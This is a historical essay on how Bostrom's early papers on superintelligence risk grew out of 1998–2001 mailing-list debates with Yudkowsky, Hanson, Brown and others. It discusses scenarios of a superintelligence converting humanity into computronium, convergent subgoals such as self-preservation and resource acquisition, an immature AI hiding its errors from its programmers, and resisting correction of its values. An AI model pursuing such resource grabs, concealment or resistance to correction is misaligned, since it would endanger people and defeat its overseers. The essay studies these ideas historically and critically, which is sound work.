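# The first academic papers on superintelligence as an existential risk, 2002–2003

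## The people, the mailing lists and the vocabulary

In 2002 and 2003 the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom published two papers on what might go wrong if people built machines far more intelligent than themselves. "Existential Risks" (2002) catalogued the ways humanity might die out or permanently lose most of its potential, and ranked badly programmed superintelligence high among them. The six-page "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" (2003) discussed the goals designers should give such a machine and introduced the example of an AI that turns the world into paperclips to the academic literature. Much of the reasoning in both papers developed outside universities, on email lists where Bostrom had been arguing with programmers, economists and amateurs since the mid-1990s.

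### Transhumanism and its lists

Transhumanism is the view that people can, and ought to, use technology to get past the limits of their biology. In *Transhumanist Declaration*, Bostrom (1998) says he used to give roughly this one-sentence definition in conversation. The biologist Julian Huxley had used the word in print in 1957, but Max More, a British-born philosopher who had moved to California, had more influence on the movement of the 1990s. According to Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They meant "extropy" as a metaphorical opposite of entropy, the tendency of things to run down. Extropianism, More's version of transhumanism, added a belief in boundless expansion and "dynamic optimism" and, in its early years, a strong libertarian streak. The Observer (1995)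 found a loose association of computer programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians.

Bostrom wanted something more respectable. In February 1998, while at the London School of Economics, he told the extropians about the new World Transhumanist Association, which he had founded with the philosopher David Pearce. Bostrom's *Announcement* (1998) gave the association's aim as turning transhumanism into "a mainstream academic discipline" and promised to publicise the risks of the new technologies as well as the benefits. The association's journal later published "Existential Risks".

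The Extropy Institute's email list, known as "the Extropians list", mattered more than its conferences. More (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, recalled that it began in 1991 or 1992. At first only paying members could read it, and they could not copy messages to outsiders, according to a post by a member named Harvey Newstrom. Yudkowsky (1999) quoted the post with horror because Newstrom had added that nobody archived the early messages. More reassured him that he had kept practically all of them. By May 1998 More had opened the main list to everybody, explicitly including anti-extropians, and set up a separate one for institute members (More 1998, *META: Extropians list to become two lists*). *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* (2026) provides a searchable archive of about 256,000 messages from twenty years.

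Arguments on the list moved quickly. On 6 December 1998 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a young programmer, posted an attack on Bostrom's views about the morality of superintelligent machines. A third member joined in nine hours later, and Bostrom posted his full answer the next evening. Members usually quoted an opponent's message a few lines at a time and replied under each piece. This made evasions easier to spot, but it also let people dispute conclusions for days without agreeing on what they were talking about. In September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson tried to limit discussion to one well-defined question, whether the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge was right to expect very fast change after the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Many participants preferred to discuss their own theories, and Hanson gave up within a fortnight, after deciding that Vinge's idea was itself too vague to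 keep the discussion focused. Yudkowsky summed up the discussion in mock-biblical verse, in which each speaker discovers that the great event belongs to his own profession.

Posts to the mailing lists appeared without review by a referee or editor. Bostrom acknowledges in his history that their quality varied, "putting it mildly", but maintains that the best were well ahead of anything in books or journals. As a participant, he had reason to think well of them, though his own papers are some evidence for the claim. In *LIST: Singularitarians*, Yudkowsky (1999) recorded three standing complaints: too little talk of what to do now, nobody with the money to do it, and too many poor posts.

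Yudkowsky's first remedy was a restricted list for people who wanted to bring about superintelligence as fast as possible. It barred discussion of ethics and of whether the future its members were working toward was desirable. In February 2000 he started another list, SL4, where such questions were welcome. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised for how startling an idea about future technology is. According to a former member's account in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, he believed that most people cannot think clearly about technology too many levels beyond what they already know, so those who could should have a place to themselves. SL4 had moderators, and in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list. Many people read both lists.

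### Three participants

Nick Bostrom found the Extropians mailing list in 1996, as a graduate student in London, according to Khatchadourian's magazine profile *The Doomsday Invention* (2015). His doctoral thesis centred on the Doomsday Argument, an attempt to infer from probability theory how long humanity is likely to last. He was teaching at Yale in 2001 and then moved to Oxford, where he founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005.

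Eliezer Yudkowsky was nineteen at the time of the December 1998 exchange and had no degree or academic post. In July 2000 he and others founded the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit through which he hoped to build a self-improving AI. It later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky was at first enthusiastic about superintelligence but is now one of the best-known opponents of building it. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes this reversal from the enthusiasts' side.

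Robin Hanson held a health-policy fellowship at Berkeley in 1998 and later taught economics at George Mason University. He had written about how copied minds would affect an unregulated economy and about races to colonise space. On the list he was the one who asked for growth rates, and he doubted that machine intelligence would transform the world as abruptly as Yudkowsky expected.

### The vocabulary

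Bostrom defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, and neither does a machine that merely equals a good scientist. The definition covers ability but not character, and members of the list disagreed about whether great ability brings good character with it.

A *seed AI* is a program designed to improve its own design repeatedly, using each improved version to make the next. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than any human at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". A seed AI need not start out superintelligent, only skilled enough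 at programming to begin the process. Each round of improvement must then make the next one possible, and Hanson and others questioned this step. List members often called the outcome "the Singularity", though some used that word for any future too strange to predict.

An *upload* is a human mind copied from a brain into a computer. In Bostrom's history, the procedure is to scan a brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons from the scan, and run a model of the whole network on a powerful computer. If it worked, the memories and personality would continue as software. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the original person would survive the transfer, but many wanted the chance to upload, and whether a future superintelligence would let them was a serious question.

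*Molecular nanotechnology* means hypothetical machines that build things atom by atom, possibly including copies of themselves. Eric Drexler wrote the first book on the idea, *Engines of Creation* (1986). Its supporters expected the technology to cure most diseases and make space travel cheap, but feared that it would also be used to build up arsenals very quickly. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines were impossible. Bostrom replied in his history that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, and both his papers treat the technology as a real possibility.

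The remaining two terms concern what an agent wants. A *supergoal*, or top goal, is something wanted for its own sake; a *subgoal* is something wanted only because it should help with another goal. Suppose a woman wants her elderly father to be well. She wants him to see a doctor, so she wants the car to start, so she wants petrol. If the doctor offers to come to the house, she stops caring about the petrol at once and loses nothing by it, while her supergoal, her father's health, stays the same.

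The distinction between subgoals and supergoals raises the question of where a machine's supergoal comes from. In September 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) quoted and answered the programmer Hal Finney, who thought it nearly contradictory to speak of a system that "chooses its own goals", because choosing requires some prior ranking of the options. Finney added that people would have to direct an AI in its early phases, and Yudkowsky agreed. Few others took up the point. Later that month, Yudkowsky (2000) complained that after weeks of discussion nobody was even bothering to tell subgoals from supergoals.

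### Why many expected superintelligence to be good

Many extropians assumed that superintelligence would turn out well. Munafo's web page *Extropianism* lists among their beliefs that it would solve all the world's problems. He presents the movement as a response to failed prophets of doom such as Thomas Malthus and Paul Ehrlich, who predicted famine without accounting for technical progress. If human inventiveness had proved those predictions wrong, a far more inventive mind seemed like the best possible news. This inference holds only if the machine works on humanity's problems, which a worried person would not take for granted.

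Other members argued that a superintelligence would have no motive to harm people. In the December 1998 thread, a member who signed as Zenarchy (1998) wrote, half joking, that it could not start a war over religion, politics, romance or territory, because such causes appeal to lesser brains, and that the real danger to humanity was stupidity. Two years later Jon Reeves asked why a machine would exterminate several billion people, when this would take time and energy and most thinking beings value diversity. Both arguments rule out hatred but not indifference. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, granted that a superintelligence would have no motive for extermination as such, but worried that it might see no particular difference between people and other matter, and use them for spare parts.

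By then Yudkowsky had changed his mind. In 1998 he had made the most ambitious case for trusting a superintelligence. He argued that if some course of action is objectively right, a mind much better than a human one will discover this and be bound by the same reasoning (Yudkowsky 1998). Programmers should therefore build an AI to seek correct answers rather than install their own. Installed values might conflict, or the programmers might define "human" so rigidly that people would live for ever, forbidden to upload or even to relieve their boredom. Errors in the starting values would either cancel out or grow, and he did not want to be nearby if they grew. In March 1999 he put the underlying belief more simply in *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, writing that with enough superintelligence one would reach the same truth whatever ideas one had started from (Yudkowsky 1999).

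On this view, "good" did not have to mean good for people. Bostrom had said that humans would want to make sure the machines were kind to them and let them upload. Yudkowsky replied that making sure of it would be immoral. He was not certain that the machines would converge on the truth, but he wrote that he hoped and prayed they would.

The case holds only if there are moral truths for a superintelligence to find and finding them would make it act on them. Bostrom (1998) was willing to suppose that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by "good" and how they intend the word to apply, but he denied that it would therefore care. He had pointed out earlier in the exchange that some very intelligent humans are wicked, and he saw no threshold of intelligence beyond which wickedness becomes impossible. He thought the designers would have to give the machine a strong desire to live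 by a moral system that valued human survival. He added that he hoped to write a paper over the Christmas holiday on controlling a superintelligence.

A handful of posts is too few to establish how many of the list's readers shared the optimism, but there is better evidence of how firmly some of them held it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, recalled that he had once accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity but had still believed that the Singularity, if people lived to see it, would be "too smart to be corrupted or lost". Whether AI was safe by default became a regular topic on SL4, and the former member quoted above remembers Yudkowsky arguing at length that it was not.

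### Chronology, 1999–2003

- March 1999: members of the Extropians list, Bostrom and Yudkowsky among them, argue over the goals of a superintelligence.
- April 1999: Yudkowsky opens his restricted list for "Singularitarians".
- 6 February 2000: the first message goes out on SL4, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.
- 27 July 2000: the Singularity Institute comes into being.
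- September 2000: the Extropians list debates the question "Why would AI want to be friendly?"
- 15 June 2001: the institute releases Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a long manuscript on how to design an AI that is benevolent towards humans.
- 2002: Bostrom's "Existential Risks" appears in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*.
- 2003: Bostrom's "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" appears in a volume of conference proceedings.

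## 1999: Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue over the goals of a superintelligence

Bostrom and Yudkowsky resumed their argument of December 1998 two months later, over a sentence in "The Transhumanist FAQ". Bostrom (1999), in *The FAQ is completed!*, presented the FAQ to the Extropians list on 20 February 1999. It ran to more than 15,000 words, and at least fifty people had contributed to it. The sentence said that the makers of an AI could build tolerance and respect for human well-being into the core of its program, as part of an "inviolable moral code". Yudkowsky wanted a note added saying that some people thought this a hideous programming mistake and doubted that it was moral. He named Billy Brown, another programmer on the list, as an ally, and suggested that the roboticist Hans Moravec might be one too. Bostrom replied, with page references, that Moravec looked forward to robots superseding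 humanity in the long run but also wanted laws requiring manufacturers to make them "securely nice in the first place".

### Mind control or motivation

Brown objected to the passage, arguing that posthumans would be fully sentient, so programming a moral code into them was mind control, which nobody could justify. Brown also argued that it would fail in the long run, because no such prohibition would bind humans forever, let alone a society of superintelligent beings able to rewrite themselves.

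Bostrom answered the moral objection by arguing that changing an existing person's mind against his will violates his rights, but that a superintelligence does not yet exist when its designers choose its values. They are choosing which of several possible persons to create, much as parents do, and they wrong nobody if the one they create is happy with its values and has a life worth living. This argument covers only the initial design. If the makers find a mistake after the machine is running, and it is by then a person who objects to correction, correcting it would violate its rights under Bostrom's own distinction.

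Bostrom answered the practical objection by saying that a being with a fundamental value does not want to change it, "per definition". The next day he went further, arguing that the machine should be free to think about morality and even to alter its fundamental values, because if he was right it would never want to alter them. He thought it might become powerful beyond human understanding and still not harm people. He saw this as selecting "human-friendly" values over "indifferent or hostile" ones, and he wanted a ban on building superintelligent robots without the friendly ones. Brown suggested that it would be enough to give the machines a thorough understanding of human moral codes and respect for them. Bostrom disagreed, because "the will must also be there".

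Brown then asked how anyone would ensure that, since a machine that starts from "harming humans is wrong" might extend the rule to all living things, conclude that killing a cow is murder, and blow up a McDonald's to save the cows. A mind much cleverer than its makers would interpret their principles in ways they had never imagined. Bostrom thought the problem became easier again with superintelligence, because the makers could state its values in a human language and give it the desire to interpret them as intended.

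That was too quick, because the makers must first install the desire to follow their intentions, which is itself a value. They cannot install it by explaining it in English to a machine that does not yet care what they mean. They would also have to do so early, while the machine was still too limited to understand them fully. Bostrom proposed confining the machine or monitoring it closely during that stage. Yudkowsky replied that its goals would still have to last into the superhuman stage, and that people could not follow what a partly developed, largely self-designed AI was doing, any more than a blind man could understand a painting pixel by pixel.

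### Whether a superintelligence needs goals

Yudkowsky's complaint was more basic than Brown's. He told Bostrom he was wrong about fundamental values. As evidence, Yudkowsky said he was trying to get rid of his own survival instinct, which evolution had given him for reasons that had nothing to do with what was right. He argued that posthumans would likewise find their own goals, whatever goals they started with, and said he had a formal result to prove it.

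Yudkowsky set out the derivation a day later, for an AI that begins with no goals at all. The AI considers two possibilities: that some goal has a value other than zero, to which it assigns an unknown probability *p*, and that every goal has a value of zero. In the second case all actions are equally good. The expected value of an action is therefore

*p* × (its value if something matters) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

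The second term vanishes and *p* multiplies every action's score equally, so the AI can choose as if something mattered as long as *p* is above zero. Thinking about what matters is then worthwhile, and it becomes the AI's first subgoal without anyone having given it. Yudkowsky called goals reached in this way "Interim" and goals imposed at startup "Arbitrary".

Bostrom made two objections. First, if we know nothing about objective values, searching for them could be horribly bad, so the calculation gives no reason to choose any action. Second, a rational agent maximises expected utility according to its current preferences, so someone who would rather play *Duke Nukem* than search for objective values is not irrational, though they may not be noble.

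The algebra is correct, but both objections to the conclusion succeed. An agent acts on a proof that something has value only if it already cares about value, so an AI that acts on the derivation must have started with at least one goal, to do whatever turns out to be worth doing. Yudkowsky could answer the first objection, since he did not claim complete ignorance and thought joy more likely to be good than pain. But an AI would have to get that probability from somewhere. He wrote that he would be happier if programmers adjusted the AI's knowledge and rules of thumb to produce the interim goals they wanted. The programmers would then still be choosing its values, by explaining them instead of commanding them. He had an engineering reason to prefer this, because he feared that a conflict between an imposed goal and the AI's own reasoned version of the same goal might drive the AI insane.

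On the evening of 25 February Yudkowsky put objective morality aside and made five points that he thought held without it:

1. He could write an AI that worked without initial goals, so simplicity favoured leaving them out.
2. An AI's choices follow from its reasoning, and anyone who wants to impose other choices has to supply other reasons. Human emotions are more than a set of starting goals. When people get angry with a man they want to hit him, but they also think worse of him.
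3. Any system that can reason about itself and learn general rules from experience can make choices. It might come to serve joy, or intelligence, or whatever its programmers told it to serve.
4. Superintelligences probably have no goal systems. Goals are one way of connecting choices to a mind, and an inessential feature of the human one.
5. Choices depend on knowledge, so they change as intelligence grows, perhaps only "in the third decimal place". An absolutely constant goal system is a chimera.

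Yudkowsky praised Bostrom's imagined machines for not being humans in disguise, but called them "complacent" because they would accept whatever goals they started with. The machines Yudkowsky imagined would pay little attention to their initial goals. He fairly described how Bostrom thought a superintelligence would regard its goals, but left out that Bostrom considered the choice of goals a matter of life and death precisely because the machine would accept them.

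Bostrom asked whether the compliment meant he might one day make Yudkowsky's list of semi-sane persons, and then rejected the fourth point. He wrote that intelligent behaviour means "smart, purposeful action", so anything that behaves intelligently has goals by definition, but it need not have emotions. A cold but shrewd military commander could feel nothing about the enemy, but he must know that he is trying to defeat them.

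Yudkowsky used "goal" to mean a separate part of a mind that a designer could include or leave out, while Bostrom used it to mean the outcome that an agent's actions aim at. A driver who brakes for a child is trying not to hit the child, even though she consults no stored list of aims. A machine could therefore lack goals in Yudkowsky's sense and have them in Bostrom's, and lacking a goal module would not make it safer. Bostrom's definition implies that an intelligent agent must aim at something, but not that its aim will stay the same, which he also needed to show. Yudkowsky's fifth point does not show that the aim would change, because an agent's choices can change while its goals stay the same. A stronger chess player chooses different moves from a weaker one but still wants to win.

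They spent the following week debating whether goals change. Yudkowsky wrote that humans switch fundamental values whenever they change religion, and that his own had moved from "eat and sleep and survive" through serving humanity and bringing about the Singularity to "do what is right". He argued that if those earlier values did not count as truly fundamental, neither would an AI's instruction to make people happy. Bostrom replied that fundamental values can change, as they may at puberty, but not through rational choice, and that people are often driven by values other than those they profess. He found "do what is right" almost vacuous.

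Yudkowsky asked for a definition, and Bostrom instead gave the example of RatioBot, which exists in a tiny two-dimensional world on a computer screen. RatioBot has a long list of possible states of that world, each with a number for its value, and a module that simulates every sequence of actions ten moves ahead. It carries out the sequence that leads to the state with the highest number. A slightly smarter model, RatioBotII, looks further ahead and sets subgoals. The subgoals change with circumstances, but the list of its fundamental values stays the same.

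The RatioBot example illustrates what a fundamental value would be, but it doesn't show that such values survive self-modification, because RatioBot cannot rewrite its list. In his reply Yudkowsky objected that the human mind does not work that way, and Bostrom agreed. By then Bostrom had also conceded that AIs of roughly human level might discover conflicts among their values and revise them, which was much of what Brown had been saying. Yudkowsky insisted that this would happen whatever anyone did. Bostrom called it an open question and thought that with enough care people could "probably" avoid mistakes that led AIs to exterminate them. He was more confident in the 2003 paper, where a main premise was that a superintelligence would keep its goals.

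### Four positions in March

In late March, members of the list turned to Yudkowsky's plan to build a seed AI. They used the word "Power" for a being far more intelligent than humans, and four of them disagreed about whether anyone should want one to exist.

Yudkowsky gave humanity at most a 30 per cent chance of surviving, according to figures of his that den Otter, a member who disagreed with him about nearly everything, quoted back to him. He thought 2020 was the most realistic date for a seed AI's ascent, but he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015. He thought uploading would come too late to help, because no human could become a Power before 2025, and 2040 was more likely. He called how the Powers would treat people a "fifty-fifty coinflip". He still preferred that gamble because he thought that, even allowing for everything that had to go right first, it offered about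 ten times the chance of all other happy outcomes combined.

These numbers imply at most about a 60 per cent chance that AI would arrive before a catastrophe, and Yudkowsky's own dates imply a lower chance. The war did not come by 2015. His even odds have even less support, because he gave them out of ignorance, and not knowing which of two outcomes will happen does not make them equally likely. He also treated the odds as a fixed fact about Powers. He concluded that "almost regardless" of whether AI was more likely to be hostile or benevolent, people should create it as fast as possible. If the designers' choices affect the odds, rushing could make a hostile AI more likely, a risk he left out.

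Den Otter drew the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. He considered any Power other than oneself an unacceptable threat, whether it began as a human or a program, because no human could predict it. He argued that a rational person should delay the Singularity, almost regardless of the consequences, until he himself could transcend. Meanwhile, that person should work on uploading and leave Earth, perhaps for Mars. Ordinary weapons worried den Otter less because he considered them "fairly dumb tech in the hands of fairly dumb people".

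Yudkowsky answered that if only one person could ever become a Power, den Otter's chance of being that person started at one in six billion and could not exceed one in a hundred. He added that everyone who reasoned as den Otter did would sabotage everyone else. den Otter then proposed that a small group pool their money and transcend simultaneously, though he had no idea what would happen next. He had also admitted that even the most altruistic person could turn into a genocidal Power. This weakens his plan, because it applies to every member of the group, including him. Brown doubted that a lone upload would be so dangerous. He argued that a brain is a tangle of neural networks that a lone upload could not improve quickly, and that by the time the upload managed a first crude alteration, many other people would have been uploaded too.

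Yudkowsky claimed one advantage for AI over uploads. He wrote that he would trust no mind unless he could see its source code, and that he would trust the AI he was designing more than himself. But a month earlier he had compared people inspecting a half-developed seed AI to the blind man with the painting. Readable code could justify trust in the program at launch, but the danger lay in what the program would become.

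Brown saw no real danger. He reasoned that a machine that could improve itself very quickly would pass from nanotechnology to something more exotic before anyone noticed, and he could not imagine it caring about "something as prosaic as its supply of atoms". If self-improvement was slow, he expected a society of different minds improving together, not a single Power. He thought people should hurry in both cases, because the longer they took to reach practical immortality, the more of them would die first.

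Bostrom replied on 27 March in two sentences. He asked why such a machine would not care. "If it is better off (however slightly) with these atoms than without them", he wrote, everyone could be dead, unless people had been wise enough to make the Power ethical. The argument holds even if the machine has no malice and matter is plentiful. It assumes Brown's scenario, in which one machine becomes too strong for anyone to resist. It also assumes that the gain from the atoms exceeds the trouble of collecting them, and that the machine pursues even tiny gains. RatioBot would pursue them, because it always picks the highest number on its list, but a machine that stopped when things were good enough might leave people alone.

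Brown attacked the first of these assumptions. He argued that a superintelligence would convert a few cubic metres of matter into a better computer and move into it. If it then thought 10^12 times faster than a human, any larger building project would seem agonisingly slow. It would rather escape into a custom-made reality, if physics allowed one, or leave for somewhere like the surface of a neutron star. He also expected it to invent its own ethics, which he thought were more likely to be correct than ours.

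At that speed a single day would feel like nearly three billion years, so Brown was right that the machine would not sit and watch. But it could set simpler machines to work on the Earth and think about other things in the meantime, and a long wait is a reason to start early. Moving to a neutron star would not protect anyone if it left such machines behind. Brown's reply shows only that a superintelligence might have better things to do, and it could do those at the same time.

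Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist who had helped with the FAQ, made a better objection. In a passage that Brown quoted, he complained that nobody was checking these ideas against reality. He argued that technology does not necessarily advance in jumps, and that if one group has some piece of knowledge, others probably have it or are close to it. This counts against the idea of a lone, unstoppable Power, which den Otter's fear and Bostrom's reply both depend on.

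### What Bostrom had before the papers

Bostrom's posts from 1998 and 1999 show that he worked out ideas that bear directly on his papers of 2002 and 2003, rather than simply passing on those of Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of these worries. In December 1998 Bostrom had already separated intelligence from goodness and left the choice of values to the designers, and in February he added that the machine would want to keep those values. He had also argued in December against coercive restraints, reasoning that nobody needs police if nobody wants to commit crimes. By the end of February he was warning that AIs merely "indifferent to human welfare" might annihilate humanity and take its resources, though he was then thinking of AIs produced by selection pressures. He had also used the phrase "badly programmed robot". Yudkowsky was his chief opponent on the central question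 of whether to build in human-friendly values from the start.

Bostrom was not the only source of these ideas. He cited Moravec for the proposal to make robots nice by design. Yudkowsky had predicted in December 1998 that there would be titanic powers "with no reason not to flatten anything in their way", but thought this would be a good thing. Two days before Bostrom's reply to Brown, Yudkowsky wrote that he would never use humanity "for spare atoms", but added that this injunction would dissolve if he became superintelligent. Yudkowsky and Brown were also more alert than Bostrom to how a well-meant value could go wrong. In these threads, Bostrom did not describe a particular mistake by which a designer produces a disaster, such as treating a subgoal as the supergoal, or give an example as plain as the paperclips.

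### Yudkowsky's later account

Yudkowsky did not concede in 1999, but he had changed his mind by September 2000. In March 2000 he was still saying, in words den Otter quoted, that there was "a significant chance" of AIs wiping people out but that it was safer to confront it sooner.

He later judged even that change half-hearted. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalls that in 2001 he recommended a friendly design "just to be sure", though he was not certain that a superintelligence could really turn everything within its reach into paperclips. He had found new justifications for the same plan instead of admitting that he had been wrong. He places the real break after a paper on general intelligence he was writing in 2002, but warns that he is unsure of the order of events and even of the years. A commenter thought the break had mostly happened about a year earlier. Bostrom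 (2002) dates the first version of "Existential Risks" to 2001, so on Yudkowsky's chronology that paper existed before he was fully convinced.

Yudkowsky says his view changed while he was writing a science-fiction story involving a physical effect that forced certain outcomes to happen, with no mind behind it. He compared this effect with human intelligence and natural selection and saw that all three restrict the future to a narrow range of possible outcomes. He called anything that does this an optimization process. Such a process needs a model connecting actions to outcomes and a function that ranks the outcomes, and a different function will lead it to different outcomes.

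Yudkowsky later kept part of what he had told Bostrom in 1999. He still distrusted the word "goal" because he thought it led people to imagine a being that might notice its goals were not what the programmers had meant and correct them. But he no longer believed that avoiding the word made a machine safe. The commenter Roko objected that not every mind is an optimization process, and said he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to become one. The objection also applies to Bostrom's attempt to settle the matter by definition.

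Yudkowsky then realized that the AI he had designed in 1997 would "pointlessly wipe out the human species". The derivation he posted in February 1999 suggests why. An AI searching for an unknown goal has reason to gather whatever would be useful for any goal, and if it never finds the goal, it never stops gathering. Yudkowsky concluded that his design would have filled all the space it could reach with generic tools, such as computers with no programs to run and energy stored for no purpose.

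## 2000–2002: The Friendly AI manuscript and its critics on the list

In September 2000 Yudkowsky took a break from *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a paper on how to build a seed AI, to write what he expected to be a small companion piece on making one friendly. It took him eight months and grew to more than twice the length of the rest of the paper. He announced it to the Extropians list on 18 April 2001 in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (Yudkowsky, 2001), asking readers to check an index of answered questions before objecting, since he had already heard quite a few objections. *Wired* covered the release the next morning in Declan McCullagh's article *Making HAL Your Pal* (2001). Eugen Leitl, who posted from a Munich university address and was the idea's most persistent critic, forwarded the article to the list.

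The April text was version 0.9, released for open comment. Version 1.0, retitled *Creating Friendly AI*, followed on 15 June. Bostrom's 2002 paper cites version 0.9, but the quotations here come from 1.0. The April table of contents already lists sections called "Subgoal stomp", "Convergent subgoals" and "Directed evolution in goal systems", as well as an interlude on the "Sysop" and a chapter on policy. According to the version history, Yudkowsky's main additions between April and June were to other parts of the manuscript. He may still have made small changes to the subgoal sections, because in 1.0 they refer to a section missing from the April contents.

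Yudkowsky and Bostrom borrowed from each other. In version 1.0 of the manuscript, Yudkowsky quotes Bostrom's definition of an existential risk and notes that badly programmed superintelligence came fourth of eleven on Bostrom's list of sudden ways to go extinct. He must have seen a draft, because at the end of April he was still asking Bostrom on the mailing list whether the paper was out.

### What a Friendly AI was supposed to be

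In February 1999 Yudkowsky had told Bostrom that superintelligences probably have no goal systems. In the manuscript Yudkowsky writes that any real-world AI will choose its actions by comparing the world as it is with the world it wants. He gives a standard formula for such a choice. Each supergoal has a weight, and the value of an outcome is the sum, over all the supergoals, of how far the outcome fulfils each one times its weight. The value of an action is then

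the sum over all possible outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (value of the outcome),

and the AI takes the action with the highest value. Subgoals do not appear in the formula. A real machine needs them because it has too little computing time to trace every action through to its final results, so it works on nearby targets instead. Much of Yudkowsky's confidence rests on this point. In his design, a subgoal has no power of its own and matters only as an estimate of what will serve the supergoals.

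Yudkowsky distinguished friendliness from obedience. When a list member claimed in January 2001 that any useful AI would be uncontrollable, he answered that this was a separate question, since Gandhi and Martin Luther King were altruistic but neither docile nor controllable. He did not want a list of prohibitions either. His working model was "volition-based Friendliness", under which the AI avoids causing pain, death or alteration that someone does not want, tries to prevent them where it sees them, and otherwise does what people ask. He thought it hopeless to force friendliness on a machine that could rewrite its own code, writing that "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost". He was sure the programmers would get some of the design wrong, so he put most of his effort into designing an AI that would want to find and correct their mistakes, partly by treating its own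 supergoals as uncertain.

### The Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe

One of the objections Yudkowsky heard most often was that an AI pursuing some harmless task would destroy everything else on the way. In October 2000 he reported a version of it from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research who had attended his talk on friendly AI. As Yudkowsky remembered it, Minsky said that an AI asked to solve the Goldbach Conjecture, an old problem about prime numbers, might wipe everyone out to prevent interference. Yudkowsky considered this a beginner's worry and had "written [Minsky] off unless something new pops up".

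In Yudkowsky's manuscript, someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, another famous conjecture related to prime numbers, then unproved. More computing power would help, so the AI turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible, and humanity dies in the process. Minsky's AI kills people because they might get in its way, whereas Yudkowsky's kills them because it can use the matter they are made of, so promising not to interfere would not save them.

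Yudkowsky first supposes that the AI is friendly. Such an AI would be working on the problem only because somebody asked it to, and it would want to fulfil people's requests. Converting the solar system would violate nearly everything it cares about, probably including the original request, since the person who wanted the proof would be dead. He calls this mistake "just a larger version of putting your shoes on before your socks". A friendly AI could make it if it did not look far enough ahead, either because it spent too little computing time on the consequences or because it knew too little to foresee them.

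Yudkowsky's remedy is to sort actions by how much checking they need. People know at once that they should check the pavement before dropping a refrigerator from a third-floor window, and that opening a bottle of Coke needs no such check. An AI could likewise use quick rules of thumb to invent a plan, then ask whether the plan could have large, irreversible effects, and study it at length if so. For the solar system, he thought it would be enough to check how many grams of matter the action affected.

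He had two further reasons not to worry much about an AI's lack of foresight. First, he thought such mistakes would become rarer as intelligence grew, and an AI able to rebuild the solar system would also be able to notice that people live there. Second, programmers would see many small mistakes in the laboratory before a fatal one. Each small mistake would also make the next less likely, because an AI that still wanted to be friendly would trace the error to its source and fix it.

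The point about intelligence is the strongest of these. The gram check is weaker than it looks, because the first self-copying machine might weigh less than a speck of dust. To notice the danger, the AI would have to count everything the machine's descendants would convert, so it would already need to be looking far ahead. The laboratory warnings depend on slow progress, but Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to go from roughly human ability to superintelligence very fast. He told designers to plan for a rise lasting weeks or hours, with no chance to recover from a serious error. He also described the bad case, in which an immature AI makes an innocent mistake that wrecks its whole goal system. The AI is not yet able to catch the error, but it is advanced enough to hide it from the programmers.

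The catastrophe can also happen without any mistake by the AI, because its programmers may have made the proof a supergoal, perhaps its only one. A person who wants the proof has reasons for wanting it, and these limit what he would do to get it. He wants somebody to hear the answer, and he doesn't want it badly enough to kill six billion people. If the programmers give the AI only the goal "prove the Riemann Hypothesis," they leave out those reasons and turn a human subgoal into the AI's supergoal.

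Yudkowsky wrote that this would take "sheer gibbering stupidity" and break almost every rule in the manuscript. But in the next paragraph he wrote that subtler forms of the same proposal were among the most common he heard from people worried about controlling AI. He thought this was because people distrust rules with exceptions, which humans abuse, and so want to fix the desired behaviour in the machine as an absolute. An intelligent person can therefore easily make the error. Programmers who avoid its crude form may still promote some less obvious subgoal, because few people could trace their own reasons, and the reasons behind those, all the way up.

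Greater intelligence helps an AI that lacks foresight, but it makes an AI with the wrong supergoal more dangerous. An AI whose only goal is the proof will get better at obtaining matter as it gets smarter, and it has no reason to regard the result as an error.

### Convergent subgoals

In the manuscript's next section, Yudkowsky explains why an AI with almost any wrong supergoal might convert the solar system. He calls some subgoals "convergent" because they serve very many different supergoals and arise without anybody designing them in. His main example is becoming more effective. An agent that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to grow roses can both use more knowledge, more energy and better tools.

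He distinguished this from selfishness. He argued that a typical goal system calls for the future to contain some capable agent with the same goals, no matter which agent it is. An equally capable stranger with identical goals who had just arrived from the star Aldebaran would do just as well. Staying alive and growing stronger are the easiest ways to make sure that such an agent exists.

The pattern has exceptions. An AI whose supergoal is to shut itself down will not try to survive. An AI whose goal cannot be undone once achieved will have no reason to survive after achieving it. Proving the Riemann Hypothesis seems to be such a goal, but the AI would still convert the solar system into computing hardware while looking for the proof.

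Yudkowsky wanted to use some convergent subgoals, such as curiosity and self-improvement, because a Friendly AI would develop them without special instructions. He wanted to avoid two others: preserving the current supergoals exactly as they stood, which would prevent the AI from correcting its makers' moral mistakes, and "destructive conversion of human bodies into computronium". He wrote that the gain from converting the whole solar system might be extremely small, but that an AI would still have reason to do it if its goals gave no value to the solar system as it is. Bostrom had made nearly the same argument to Billy Brown in March 1999, writing that a machine need only be slightly better off with people's atoms. Yudkowsky added a general account of why so many different machines would be better off with them.

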